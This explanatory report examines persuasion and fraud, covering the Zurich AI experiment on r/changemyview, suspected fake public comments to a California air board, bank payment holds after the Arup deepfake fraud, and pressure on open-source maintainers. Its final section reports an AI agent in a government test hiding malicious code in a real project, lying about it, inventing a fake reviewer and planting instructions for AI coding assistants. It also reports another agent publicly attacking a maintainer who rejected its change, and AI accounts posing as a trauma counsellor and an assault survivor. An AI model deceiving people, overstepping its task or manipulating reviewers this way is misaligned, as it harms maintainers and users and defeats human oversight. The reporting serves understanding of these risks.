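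### The experiment on r/changemyview

Users of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that change their minds, which creates a public record of successful persuasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written replies there to test whether AI could change people's views, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. Team members read each comment before posting it, to keep out harmful content, but didn't tell users that an AI had written it.

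The AI also lied about who it was. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. It reports more than a thousand comments, while The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700. The team created 34 accounts, and according to 404 Media, Reddit's spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of them, hiding their posts from other users without telling the account holder.

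In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as those of the forum's human users, and that no user had suggested an AI might be writing them. The comparison with humans is hard to interpret, partly because the AI could invent whatever experience suited its argument. Someone who changed their mind after hearing from a trauma counsellor may have been giving weight to years of practice that the AI had made up. The university later said that the results would not be published, so no journal has peer-reviewed the claims.

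The researchers disclosed the experiment themselves in an email to the moderators, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and argued that the importance of the subject justified it. The moderators announced the experiment to the forum's 3.8 million users on 26 April 2025 (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). A company or government doing the same thing would have had no reason to tell the moderators. Reddit's filters had caught most of the accounts, but presumably because they behaved like spammers rather than because of what they argued.

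### What the forum, the university and Reddit did next

The moderators complained to the university and called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The university stood by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Its ethics committee said it intended to review such studies more strictly and to consult online communities before researchers experimented on them.

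Reddit threatened legal action, and its top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In May 2025 the chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that Reddit would work with outside services to confirm that its users were human.

That check would stop many bots, but it might not have stopped this experiment. The Zurich researchers could have passed the test themselves, though passing it 34 times would have been harder if the service recognised repeat visitors. Even then, the check wouldn't confirm that the account holder wrote the comment or is a trauma counsellor.

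None of these measures is known to have made the forum's users slower to change their minds. Their decisions also differ from most others in this subject, because a user who awards a delta isn't bound by it and can return to his old opinion the next day. The university's stricter review, if it works as promised, would delay the start of studies by researchers who ask for permission.

The moderators had previously helped more than a dozen research teams whose work later appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and they had no objection to an experiment in which OpenAI used an offline archive of the forum. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research call the Zurich experiment unethical and say that the researchers failed the people they may have manipulated. The experiment may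 also harm the forum's honest users, since a real assault survivor who tells his story there now faces readers who wonder whether he exists.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on Rules 1111 and 1121, which were meant to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The rules set targets for electric models of 30% of sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, but would not have banned gas models, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. A board agenda published in April set the hearing for 6 June 2025 (South Coast AQMD, 2025).

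Before the hearing, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a utility that opposed the rules. On 6 June the board rejected the rules by seven to five.

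Klink took credit for the campaign in a sponsored article in a trade magazine that August. But the public did not learn that some of the emails might be false until 17 February 2026, more than eight months after the vote, when the Los Angeles Times published *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

No one has proved that an AI wrote any of the emails. After the article appeared, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that the company had not used AI to write them, though it offered that service and used it in other campaigns. He declined to explain how the company had generated the emails or found the people whose names were on them, citing confidentiality agreements. The case is therefore better evidence of how officials respond to emails of doubtful origin than of how well an AI persuades them.

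### Asking the supposed authors

District staff had their own reasons to doubt the emails, and they examined the language and the attached technical data, according to Planning Magazine. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names.

The staff then wrote to 172 of the supposed authors, asking whether they had sent the comments or authorised anyone to do so. Only five replied. Two confirmed their emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. Clevinger suggested the three might have forgotten.

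The district rightly said that it couldn't draw a firm conclusion from so few answers. Even if the five people who answered were a random sample of everyone named, the true share who would disown their emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, since people whose names had been used by a stranger had more reason to reply than people who had sent the emails themselves. Even 15% of 20,000 would be 3,000 false emails. At the same response rate, the staff would have had to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 answers.

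Officials who receive less mail can more easily expose false letters by replying to them. Each reply takes a few minutes, so no board member can answer 20,000 letters. Takemura describes two county commissioners in North Carolina who replied to what they thought were constituents' emails supporting a gas pipeline. The constituents told them they hadn't written the emails. CiviClick was involved in that campaign too.

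### Whether the emails changed the vote

Two members would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he was promoting a campaign he had run. The district's spokeswoman could not say whether the emails had affected the board.

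Members who voted no gave a different reason. Perez said in *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025), which his office published three days after the vote, that the rules would have been a financial burden on homeowners and small businesses. Another member, Janet Nguyen, also objected to the cost. Klink's campaign was about cost too, so the emails could still have influenced both members.

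The board also faced pressure unrelated to false names. Nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, according to Klink. Legal Planet's *These SoCal Clean Air Rules are Being Smeared* (2025), written on the eve of the vote, describes a coordinated campaign that presented the rules as a ban on gas appliances. Antonio Villaraigosa, a candidate for governor, asked the board to reject the rules two days before the vote, San Diego Voice & Viewpoint reported. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many worried about cost, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Despite its headline, the article lists these other influences. The emails may have swayed the two deciding votes, but nobody has shown that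 they did.

If the emails influenced the board, it probably wasn't because they argued well, since the board had already heard the case about cost from mayors and companies. The emails seemed to show how many residents agreed with that case, and an elected official may care about that even if she finds every email unconvincing. But an email is evidence of a resident's opinion only if a resident holds that opinion.

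### Inquiries and a new law

In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules. The Sierra Club also sent the letter to four district attorneys. When Takemura wrote about the case, none of them had opened a formal investigation. Nastri told the board that month that the district was considering a "more aggressive" check of the emails and a secure website for future comments.

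State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill, SB 1159, shortly after the newspaper's February report. The Assembly passed it 74–0 on 13 August, and the Senate gave final approval 37–0 a week later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, almost 19 months after the board's vote.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. California already had a law against deceptive bots, but an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes it as covering sales and elections, which leaves out letters to a regulator. The new law also excludes AI systems from the "persons" with a right to comment or request records. Residents may still use AI to help with their own letters,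 unless they send far more than an ordinary person would.

Under SB 1159, agencies "may" use a tool to detect AI, but they don't have to check anything or postpone a vote while they do. Banks in some countries can hold a payment they find suspicious, but SB 1159 creates no similar hold for a board that receives many suspicious emails.

The law might not have covered the South Coast emails either. If Clevinger is right that no AI wrote them, the new prohibition wouldn't apply, even if thousands used people's names without permission. Other laws on fraud or identity theft might still apply. CiviClick supports SB 1159 and says that its platform already complies. An AI detector also couldn't show whether the named sender had approved a letter. It could flag a letter that a resident wrote herself and tidied up with ChatGPT, and pass one that another person wrote and sent in her name without asking.

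### Delay, and who pays for it

The check at South Coast came too late to slow the decision, and its results didn't lead the board to reopen it. The board sent the rules back to a committee after the June vote, months before the public knew about the false names, and in March 2026 it still had no timetable for reconsidering them. The district kept regulating in the meantime, and its December 2025 agenda proposed a January hearing on another amendment to Rule 1111. The defeat therefore seems to have caused the delay to the larger rules, and there is no sign that extra checking did.

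Delaying a rule may serve its opponents as well as rejecting it. Slowing down is therefore a poor defense when the suspicious letters are objections, because a board that postpones its vote to investigate them gives the objectors part of what they wanted.

Air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area faced a similar campaign through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI-written letters. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who denied writing letters that carried their names. The group behind the campaign denied using AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported in October that the regulators had recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The group claimed victory, but that doesn't show that the letters caused the delay. The timing alone doesn't show that suspicion of the letters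 caused it either.

There is better evidence that sheer volume slows officials down. The vice mayor of Vacaville, a city in northern California, said that AI-generated requests for public records were delaying the city's replies to residents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). A second new law, AB 1821, will give agencies ten business days to decide on a records request instead of ten calendar days, which normally adds four days. The longer deadline applies to everyone's requests, including those from people who don't use AI. The law firm Sheppard, in *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026), sees both laws as preparation for more requests from AI agents.

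The same newspaper article mentions Objector.ai, a British service that uses AI to find grounds for objecting to planning applications and write the objections. If such services spread, an AI that needs a building permit may wait longer even if the planning officer trusts it completely, because the officer also has to read the neighbours' AI-written objections.

Honest participants lose in other ways too. A Sierra Club policy strategist told a Senate committee that her group and its partners had spent years organising communities and submitting comments on the South Coast rules, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. Some opponents were just as sincere, including the two people who confirmed their emails and many of those who came to the hearing. If board members now discount emails in bulk, they will discount these people's opinions along with the fake ones.

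Checking comments as they arrive could spare them much of this. The Bay Area regulator has said that it may replace emailed comments with a web form, which could ask each sender to click a confirmation link the same day. This would take an honest resident about a minute, and nobody could plausibly have forgotten a comment sent minutes earlier. It wouldn't delay the vote, because the checking would be finished before the hearing. The link would catch a campaign that used real people's addresses without their knowledge, but not one whose organizers had set up thousands of addresses and could click the links themselves.

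## Bank rules that delay payments when manipulation is suspected

The South Coast regulator asked people about their emails too late to affect the vote, and in early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup checked a payment request too late to save about US$25 million. The UK, Singapore and the US have rules that let a bank, the police or a broker pause a suspicious payment for a limited time while someone checks it. By then the customer has usually agreed to pay and trusts the person who asked, so the suspicion comes from the institution, which adds days to a decision the customer thinks she has already made.

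### The video meeting at Arup

Dezeen reports that the fraud began when an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. According to a CNN story on the website of the Oregon television station KTVZ, the request for secrecy made him suspect a phishing email, in which a fraudster poses as someone the reader trusts. He had recognised a common tactic, and in the persuasion knowledge model, resistance starts with that recognition.

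A video call then removed his doubts. The others on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he knew, but all were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. Arup later confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. The fake finance chief asked for 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and the employee sent HK$200 million, which Fortune (2024) converted to $25.6 million. He discovered the fraud only when he raised the matter with headquarters. All the money had gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

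The employee had doubted a message, and he may well have treated seeing and hearing its supposed senders on the video call as a check. But the fraudsters had set up the call, so it was part of what he needed to check. He did not make a separate call to the finance chief, on a number from the company's own directory, before the first transfer. That call might have taken ten minutes. The transfers averaged about HK$13 million, and if they were of similar size, even a call after the first one would have saved more than nine tenths of the money.

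His early suspicion was correct, but it did not change what he did. According to published accounts, AI produced the faces and voices, but nothing in them suggests that it planned the fraud or argued better than a human could. The case shows the effect of convincing impersonation rather than skilled argument.

This general type of fraud is growing in Singapore. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) counts 262 cases in the first half of 2026 in which fraudsters posed as a company's suppliers, clients or executives, up from 156 a year earlier. Losses nearly tripled to S$57.3 million. Some of these fraudsters used "digital manipulation", but the police give no separate count of deepfakes.

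### Four business days in the UK

A British bank normally has to get a payment into the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments. A bank with doubts could refuse the payment, usually giving its reasons, but the law did not let it hold the money while it investigated, according to a Treasury note on the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's website. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) allowed such holds from 30 October 2024.

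The payer's bank may hold a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the customer ordered it because of someone else's fraud or dishonesty. The bank has until the end of the next business day to establish those grounds. The hold can last only as long as the bank needs to contact the customer or anyone else who can help, and it cannot go beyond the fourth business day after the bank received the order. The rule covers payments in sterling within the UK, so it wouldn't have helped Arup's Hong Kong office.

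Suppose a caller posing as a police officer persuades Ruth to move £6,000 to a "safe" account, and she orders the payment on Monday morning in a week without public holidays.

| Day | Without a hold | With the longest hold |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The bank receives Ruth's order | The bank receives Ruth's order |
| Tuesday | The money must arrive by the end of the day | The bank must establish its grounds and tell Ruth about the delay, the reasons and anything it needs from her |
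| Wednesday and Thursday | The fraudster can move the money on | The bank questions Ruth and contacts others who may know more |
| Friday | The money may be impossible to trace | The hold must end by the end of the day, and the bank pays or refuses |

The hold adds three business days to the normal deadline. If Ruth had given the order on a Thursday, the hold could have moved the deadline from Friday to Wednesday, adding five calendar days. The difference may seem larger to Ruth, since many British transfers arrive within seconds. If the bank becomes suspicious only on Wednesday, it is too late to use the rule.

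The regulations don't create a separate way to appeal a hold. The bank must give Ruth an explanation, unless doing so would be illegal, and cover any charges or interest she owes because of the delay, even if it eventually refuses the payment. The regulations don't require it to compensate her for other losses, such as a house sale that falls through.

Banks also have a financial reason to use the rule. Since 7 October 2024, they have had to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending money through the UK's Faster Payments system, according to *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), a consultation by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. But when a bank holds an honest payment by mistake, the customer bears much of the inconvenience, so banks may hold more payments than their customers would like.

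### Singapore's orders for people who reject the warning

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, which came into force on 1 July 2025, deals with people whom a warning has failed to stop. Chua (2025), in *Police can control bank accounts of scam victims in S'pore*, describes them as "stubborn" victims who insist they are not being scammed despite the evidence.

In Singapore, a police officer may order banks to restrict someone's accounts if the officer reasonably believes that the account holder will send money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow on a scammer's behalf. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), the order must be necessary to protect the account holder, and the police must have tried every other way of convincing them. The police normally send the order to the country's seven main retail banks, and it blocks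 transfers, the use of cash machines and credit. The account holder can ask the police to release money for bills and daily expenses.

The police can issue an order for up to 30 days and extend it up to five times, by up to 30 days each time, for a maximum of 180 days. The customer or a joint account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

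They have rarely used this power. They had issued two orders by 20 August 2025 (The Star, *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025*, 2025) and 18 by the end of June 2026. The Singapore Police Force recorded 16,821 scam cases in the first half of 2026 alone.

The early outcomes suggest that it can be hard to change a victim's mind. The police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one because they no longer thought the person was at risk. Two had reached the limit of five extensions, and nine were still in force. If each extension ran for the full 30 days, the police had spent about six months on each of the two cases that reached the limit without concluding that it was safe to lift the order.

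### Eleven weeks for older US investors

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, allows much longer holds than the UK does. Its rule *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, in effect since 2018, covers customers aged 65 or over, as well as younger adults who the firm reasonably believes can't protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment. The firm may hold a withdrawal or a securities trade if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting the customer, has done so or will try to.

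A supervisor, compliance officer or lawyer at the firm decides whether to place a hold. The firm must start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must also notify everyone authorised to trade on the account and the "trusted contact", someone the customer named in advance, but it can leave out anyone it suspects of taking part in the exploitation. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days. If the review supports the suspicion, the firm can add 10 more. If it has also reported the case to a state authority or a court, it can add a further 30, for a maximum of 55 business days, or about 11 weeks.

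The rule has no appeal process for customers, though a court, state regulator or other competent agency can end a hold early or extend it. Using the rule is optional, and a firm that follows it doesn't break certain other FINRA rules by delaying a customer's instructions.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) cites a 2020 survey in which about 53% of responding firms had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. 59% of respondents reported that these matters took an average of 51 to 100 business days. The survey counted firms, so it doesn't show what share of holds ran that long. Firms spend much of the time waiting for investigators. The association representing adult protective services, the agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, told FINRA that financial cases can take more than a year.

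### New rules in 2025 and 2026, and the part AI plays in them

In January 2026 FINRA proposed raising the maximum hold for older and vulnerable investors from 55 to 145 business days, about 29 weeks. A firm would have to keep asking the authorities about the case and could extend the hold only if it had received no answer and still suspected exploitation. FINRA also proposed a "speed bump" delay of up to five business days when a firm suspects fraud against any customer.

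Firms and investor groups wanted a longer speed-bump delay, and FINRA doubled it to ten business days. On 13 August 2026 it sent that version to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, for approval. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that the longer delay would give firms more time to reach the customer and perhaps meet her in person. InvestmentNews also reports that the US Senate has unanimously passed a bill letting mutual funds pause withdrawals when they suspect exploitation of older investors.

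FINRA's proposals respond partly to AI. It wrote in the January notice that criminals' use of technology and AI made scams harder for firms and investors to identify, and InvestmentNews mentions AI imitations of relatives, advisers and officials. But the proposed hold would apply equally to a fraud that a human ran by phone without AI.

The UK regulations and Singapore's Act address fraud in general. Singapore's government proposed limiting the orders to scams run largely by phone or online, not face-to-face cheating, according to Marketing-Interactive. A scam call from an AI would be covered because it is made by phone, whether or not anyone knows the caller is an AI.

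Singapore's main retail banks have also introduced waiting periods before a customer can raise her transfer limit or change her contact details. Since October 2025 they have blocked or held some transactions that would move large sums out of accounts with high balances. Police describe these as measures against scams generally. Singapore is testing whether AI models trained on data from several banks can detect more scam payments.

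### Whether a pause or warning stops the loss

A pause is meant to counter the urgency that fraudsters create. FINRA wants firms to speak to customers away from the fraudster's influence. It cites research suggesting that strong emotion makes people more susceptible to fraud and that knowing about a specific scam can help protect them from it. According to the law firm EMM Legal, a British minister said in 2024 that the UK rule would give banks time to "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent". This evidence makes it plausible that a pause helps, but it doesn't measure how many people change their minds during one.

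In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police and partner banks sent more than 11,700 warning text messages to over 9,180 victims. The police say these messages averted more than S$99.5 million in losses, or about S$10,800 per person. They estimate that all their interventions with victims prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses, compared with S$410.6 million lost to reported scams. These estimates depend on what the victims would otherwise have lost, which nobody can observe. Some might have stopped on their own, and the police report no comparison group of victims who received no message.

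The national trend is also a poor test of these measures. Scam cases in Singapore fell by 14.4% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, after the restriction orders and the banks' new holds began. Over that period the authorities also put pressure on Apple, Google and Meta, limited the number of phone lines a person could register and introduced caning for scammers. Cases had already fallen by 26% the year before, when neither the orders nor the holds were in force.

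People check for scams when checking is easy. Singapore's scam helpline receives about 500 calls a day, and about 84% of its calls have come from people asking whether something is a scam. Singapore's main banks now send a notification through their apps when they phone a customer, so the customer can check whether the caller is from the bank. Verification like this takes seconds rather than days, but the customer has to have enough doubt to look.

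### How fraudsters prepare victims for the bank's questions

A fraudster can remove that doubt before the bank calls. In 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, victims made the transfers themselves. A typical caller poses as a bank or insurance employee and reports a suspicious transaction. When the victim denies knowing about it, the caller passes her to someone posing as a government official, who accuses her of money laundering and tells her to move her savings to a "safety account".

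A victim who believes this has a reason to mislead her bank, because she thinks she is protecting her savings or helping an investigation. The caller could tell her that bank staff are under suspicion and give her an answer to use, such as that the money is for building work. She would then repeat that answer when the bank asks what the payment is for. The bank's warning may even strengthen his story if he predicted that the bank would try to stop her.

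Investment fraudsters also provide false confirmation by inviting people into WhatsApp groups where a "mentor" gives stock tips and other "members", who are also scammers, vouch for him. If a sceptical newcomer asks the group about its experience, everyone who answers is part of the fraud, as on the Arup employee's video call.

The bank may learn more from someone the fraudster hasn't coached. The UK rule lets the bank contact third parties, and the American rule involves the trusted contact. But only 42% of US investors in a 2024 survey said they had authorised one, while 53% said they had not. Some lonely victims may have nobody suitable to name.

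A pause also gives the fraudster more time to persuade the customer. If he phones every evening and the bank phones once, she may be more certain after four days than she was before. A more persuasive AI would gain more from the delay. The forewarning experiments suggest that extra time helps people who are motivated to think of objections, and a victim who trusts the caller isn't. The hold protects her money while it lasts, but the bank must then either refuse the payment or let the money go to the fraudster.

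Fraudsters can also get around a hold on transfers by asking for payment in another form. Singapore's police report that victims hand over cash, gold, luxury watches or their bank cards. A victim may withdraw the cash by telling the bank it is for renovations. The police now train bank staff and dealers in precious metals to intervene.

### The cost of stopping honest payments

Holds also delay honest payments, and because fraud is rare, these can far outnumber the fraudulent ones. Suppose 100 of every million payments are fraudulent, and a bank's system flags 80 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand honest payments. The bank then holds about 1,000 honest payments along with the 80 fraudulent ones, so about 93% of the payments it delays are honest.

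If fraudsters learned to make their payments look more ordinary and the system caught only 40, the bank would still delay the same 1,000 honest customers. The bank could lower its threshold to catch more fraud, but then more honest people would wait. Some holds on fraudulent payments would also fail to prevent a loss, because the victims would insist on paying and convince the bank to release the money.

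FINRA says mistaken holds may cause customers to miss an investment or a payment deadline, resent the intrusion or move their money to another firm. It says it is "unable to gauge" the size of these effects, and it originally chose five days over ten partly because a longer hold could harm investors more. The American Securities Association, which represents regional brokerage firms, supports short delays but objects to months-long freezes for "investors who have done everything right", according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*.

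Singapore's orders should affect fewer people who aren't being scammed, because the police must believe the person will pay a scammer and must first try to persuade her not to. But each order is much more disruptive. Ten of the first 12 recipients had to ask the police for access to money for daily expenses, and the police approved every request. The government decided not to prioritise gentler restrictions, such as spending limits, after banks said these would require major changes to their systems.

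Customers can also choose a delay. About 589,000 bank customers in Singapore have used Money Lock to lock almost S$49 billion, an average of about S$83,000 each, so that someone who gets into their online accounts can't easily take it. They decide in advance which savings they won't need quickly, so the bank doesn't have to guess. A landowner could do something similar by telling every developer that she never signs anything until her lawyer has had it for two weeks, however good the offer sounds.

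### If the persuader is honest

All these rules require suspected wrongdoing. UK banks must suspect fraud or dishonesty, and Singapore's police must believe that the money will go to a scammer or benefit one. FINRA's definition of exploitation is somewhat broader, because it includes gaining control of someone's money through "undue influence" as well as deception or intimidation. That might cover a persuader who never lies but exploits an older person's dependence on him.

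An AI that identifies itself, tells the truth and offers a fair price gives a bank no such grounds for delay, even if it argues better than any human. If it persuades Ruth to switch her electricity supplier, her first payment should go through in the usual time. The bank might still hold the payment by mistake, but a real supplier could resolve this by confirming its account details.

A rule for honest but extremely persuasive AI would need a different trigger, such as any large contract that an AI negotiated, and the person doing the check would need to ask a different question. A bank can check whether the police officer on the phone exists, and that settles whether Ruth should pay. With an honest AI, the supplier exists, the price is right and the contract contains what the AI described. The checker would have to work out whether she would have agreed to the same offer from a less persuasive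 caller, which a phone call can't establish.

Payment rules would do little to help the landowner even if the developer's AI were dishonest. In a cable deal, the developer pays her for a right over her land, so a hold on her outgoing payments would not delay her signature.

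## Open-source maintainers under pressure from AI agents

A change to an open-source program normally waits until a maintainer approves it, whereas a bank pauses a payment only when it suspects fraud. In July 2026 an AI agent invented people to pressure one maintainer into approving malicious code, and the maintainer refused. Suspicion of AI seems to have played no part in this, because the student who raised the alarm thought he was arguing with a human.

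### What a maintainer decides

Anyone can read, copy and improve an open-source program. People often propose changes through a "pull request" on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, reads the request and either merges the change into the program or closes the request. If she merges it, everyone who installs the next version gets the change, and some computers install new versions automatically.

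She can read the code, which gives her more to judge than the loan customers had. But a harmful line can be hard to spot in a long change, and few volunteers have time to test every proposal fully. So she also considers whether the sender has done good work before and whether other users support the change. In *UK Cyber Test*, a post on a security company's blog, Gooding warns that an AI agent could fake both.

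### A bug fix with malicious code inside

The agent was in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It gave them open internet access and switched off some of the safeguards in their public versions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in ten runs and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, took 17 of those actions.

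In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that it could get into the simulated network by planting code in myNetwork, a real network-scanning program unrelated to the test. It submitted a working bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. AISI had not told it to deceive anyone.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the hidden code and posted a public warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless. It then used a second name to pose as a German engineer who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. It also edited its earlier posts and claimed the malicious code was an accidental leftover. Demir stood by his warning, but he told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone" (NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*).

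According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help evaluate it. Both checks supported his first conclusion. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons and confirmed that it contained malware.

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, while press reports give much of the credit to Demir. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, who may have had doubts before the warning. The maintainer did object to what the code did, after a stranger had pointed it out. Nobody has reported whether the invented engineer's endorsement influenced the maintainer, or whether the maintainer suspected an AI.

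Demir's response is better documented. The agent's arguments weakened his confidence, but he relied on a test instead of letting them decide the matter. If SC Media has the order of events right, skilled persuasion slowed his decision by prompting him to check. Gooding puts the test before the warning, in which case the agent's replies can't have prompted it.

The check was itself risky, because running the code briefly gave the agent control inside the isolated environment, though it didn't get out or retrieve any passwords. The agent had also hidden instructions for AI coding assistants in a discussion page of another project by the same developer. Someone who asks an AI for a second opinion therefore has to consider that the persuader may have planted something for that AI to read.

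### How long the maintainer was under pressure

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code merged. That figure is probably too high, because Gooding gives 34.5 hours as the length of the whole run, and Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the agent turned to GitHub only after its permitted attempts had failed. The agent's side of the exchange was therefore shorter than the full run, but the published accounts don't give its length.

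They also don't report how long the maintainer took to decide, or how long this maintainer usually takes. Demir's warning may even have sped up the decision, because closing a request takes seconds once the maintainer believes it contains malware.

One obstacle was in place before anyone became suspicious, because GitHub can hold back the automated tests on a newcomer's change until a maintainer approves them. The Hacker News reports that the tests on this change were still waiting for approval. GitHub introduced this hold in 2021, after people abused its free testing computers to mine cryptocurrency.

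### Two years of patience at XZ Utils

The people behind the XZ Utils attack took far longer. XZ Utils is a file-compression package found on most Linux systems, and a volunteer, Lasse Collin, had long maintained it largely alone. The software engineer Russ Cox later built a timeline of the attack from public emails and code records.

An account named Jia Tan sent a small first change in late 2021 and kept contributing useful work. In spring 2022, other accounts began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over some control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023, Jia Tan could merge changes directly. In February 2024, the account released a version with a hidden back door that could have given the attackers access to vast numbers of servers.

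Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the back door in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. The infected version had not yet reached most servers. The accounts appeared to be run by people, though nobody has publicly established who they were.

The complaints made Collin's caution look like neglect, which pressured him to decide faster. But Jia Tan won his trust mainly through two years of real work, not argument. Spending another week on each change would have helped little, because by the end the attacker was approving the changes. An AI agent could keep up such work for just as long, at little cost and on many projects at once. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a security researcher quoted by NDTV, expects autonomous agents to dramatically increase the scale of such attempts.

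Publicity about the attack gave other maintainers a chance to recognise the tactic. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, said that several people with little record of contributing had emailed it asking to become maintainers of a popular project. It gave none of them access. With the Open Source Security Foundation, it published a list of warning signs, including strangers who are friendly but persistent in asking to become maintainers. A volunteer who has read the list may see an eager offer of help as a possible tactic, which is the "change of meaning" in Friestad and Wright's model.

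### An agent that attacked a maintainer in public

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a small change meant to speed up matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer who knew the agent was an AI, rejected it because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution and had set this simple task aside for newcomers to learn on. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice and of protecting his own status.

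Shambaugh didn't give in, and the agent later posted an apology. An anonymous person who claimed to have set it up said they had not told it to write the attack. In his account, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side. The attack may have won over some bystanders, and other volunteer maintainers may now hesitate before refusing an agent's work.

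Like the loan customers, Shambaugh refused without a long conversation because he knew he was dealing with a machine. The customers thought the bot was incompetent, but Shambaugh was applying a rule about who could contribute, so he didn't need to suspect manipulation or find anything wrong with the code.

### How often maintainers give in

These cases can't show how often such pressure works. An attack that succeeded with 19 maintainers out of 20 would still fail with one, and that failure might be the only case the public heard about. The XZ back door almost succeeded without anyone noticing. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions. It adds that several of the attempts nearly succeeded, and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

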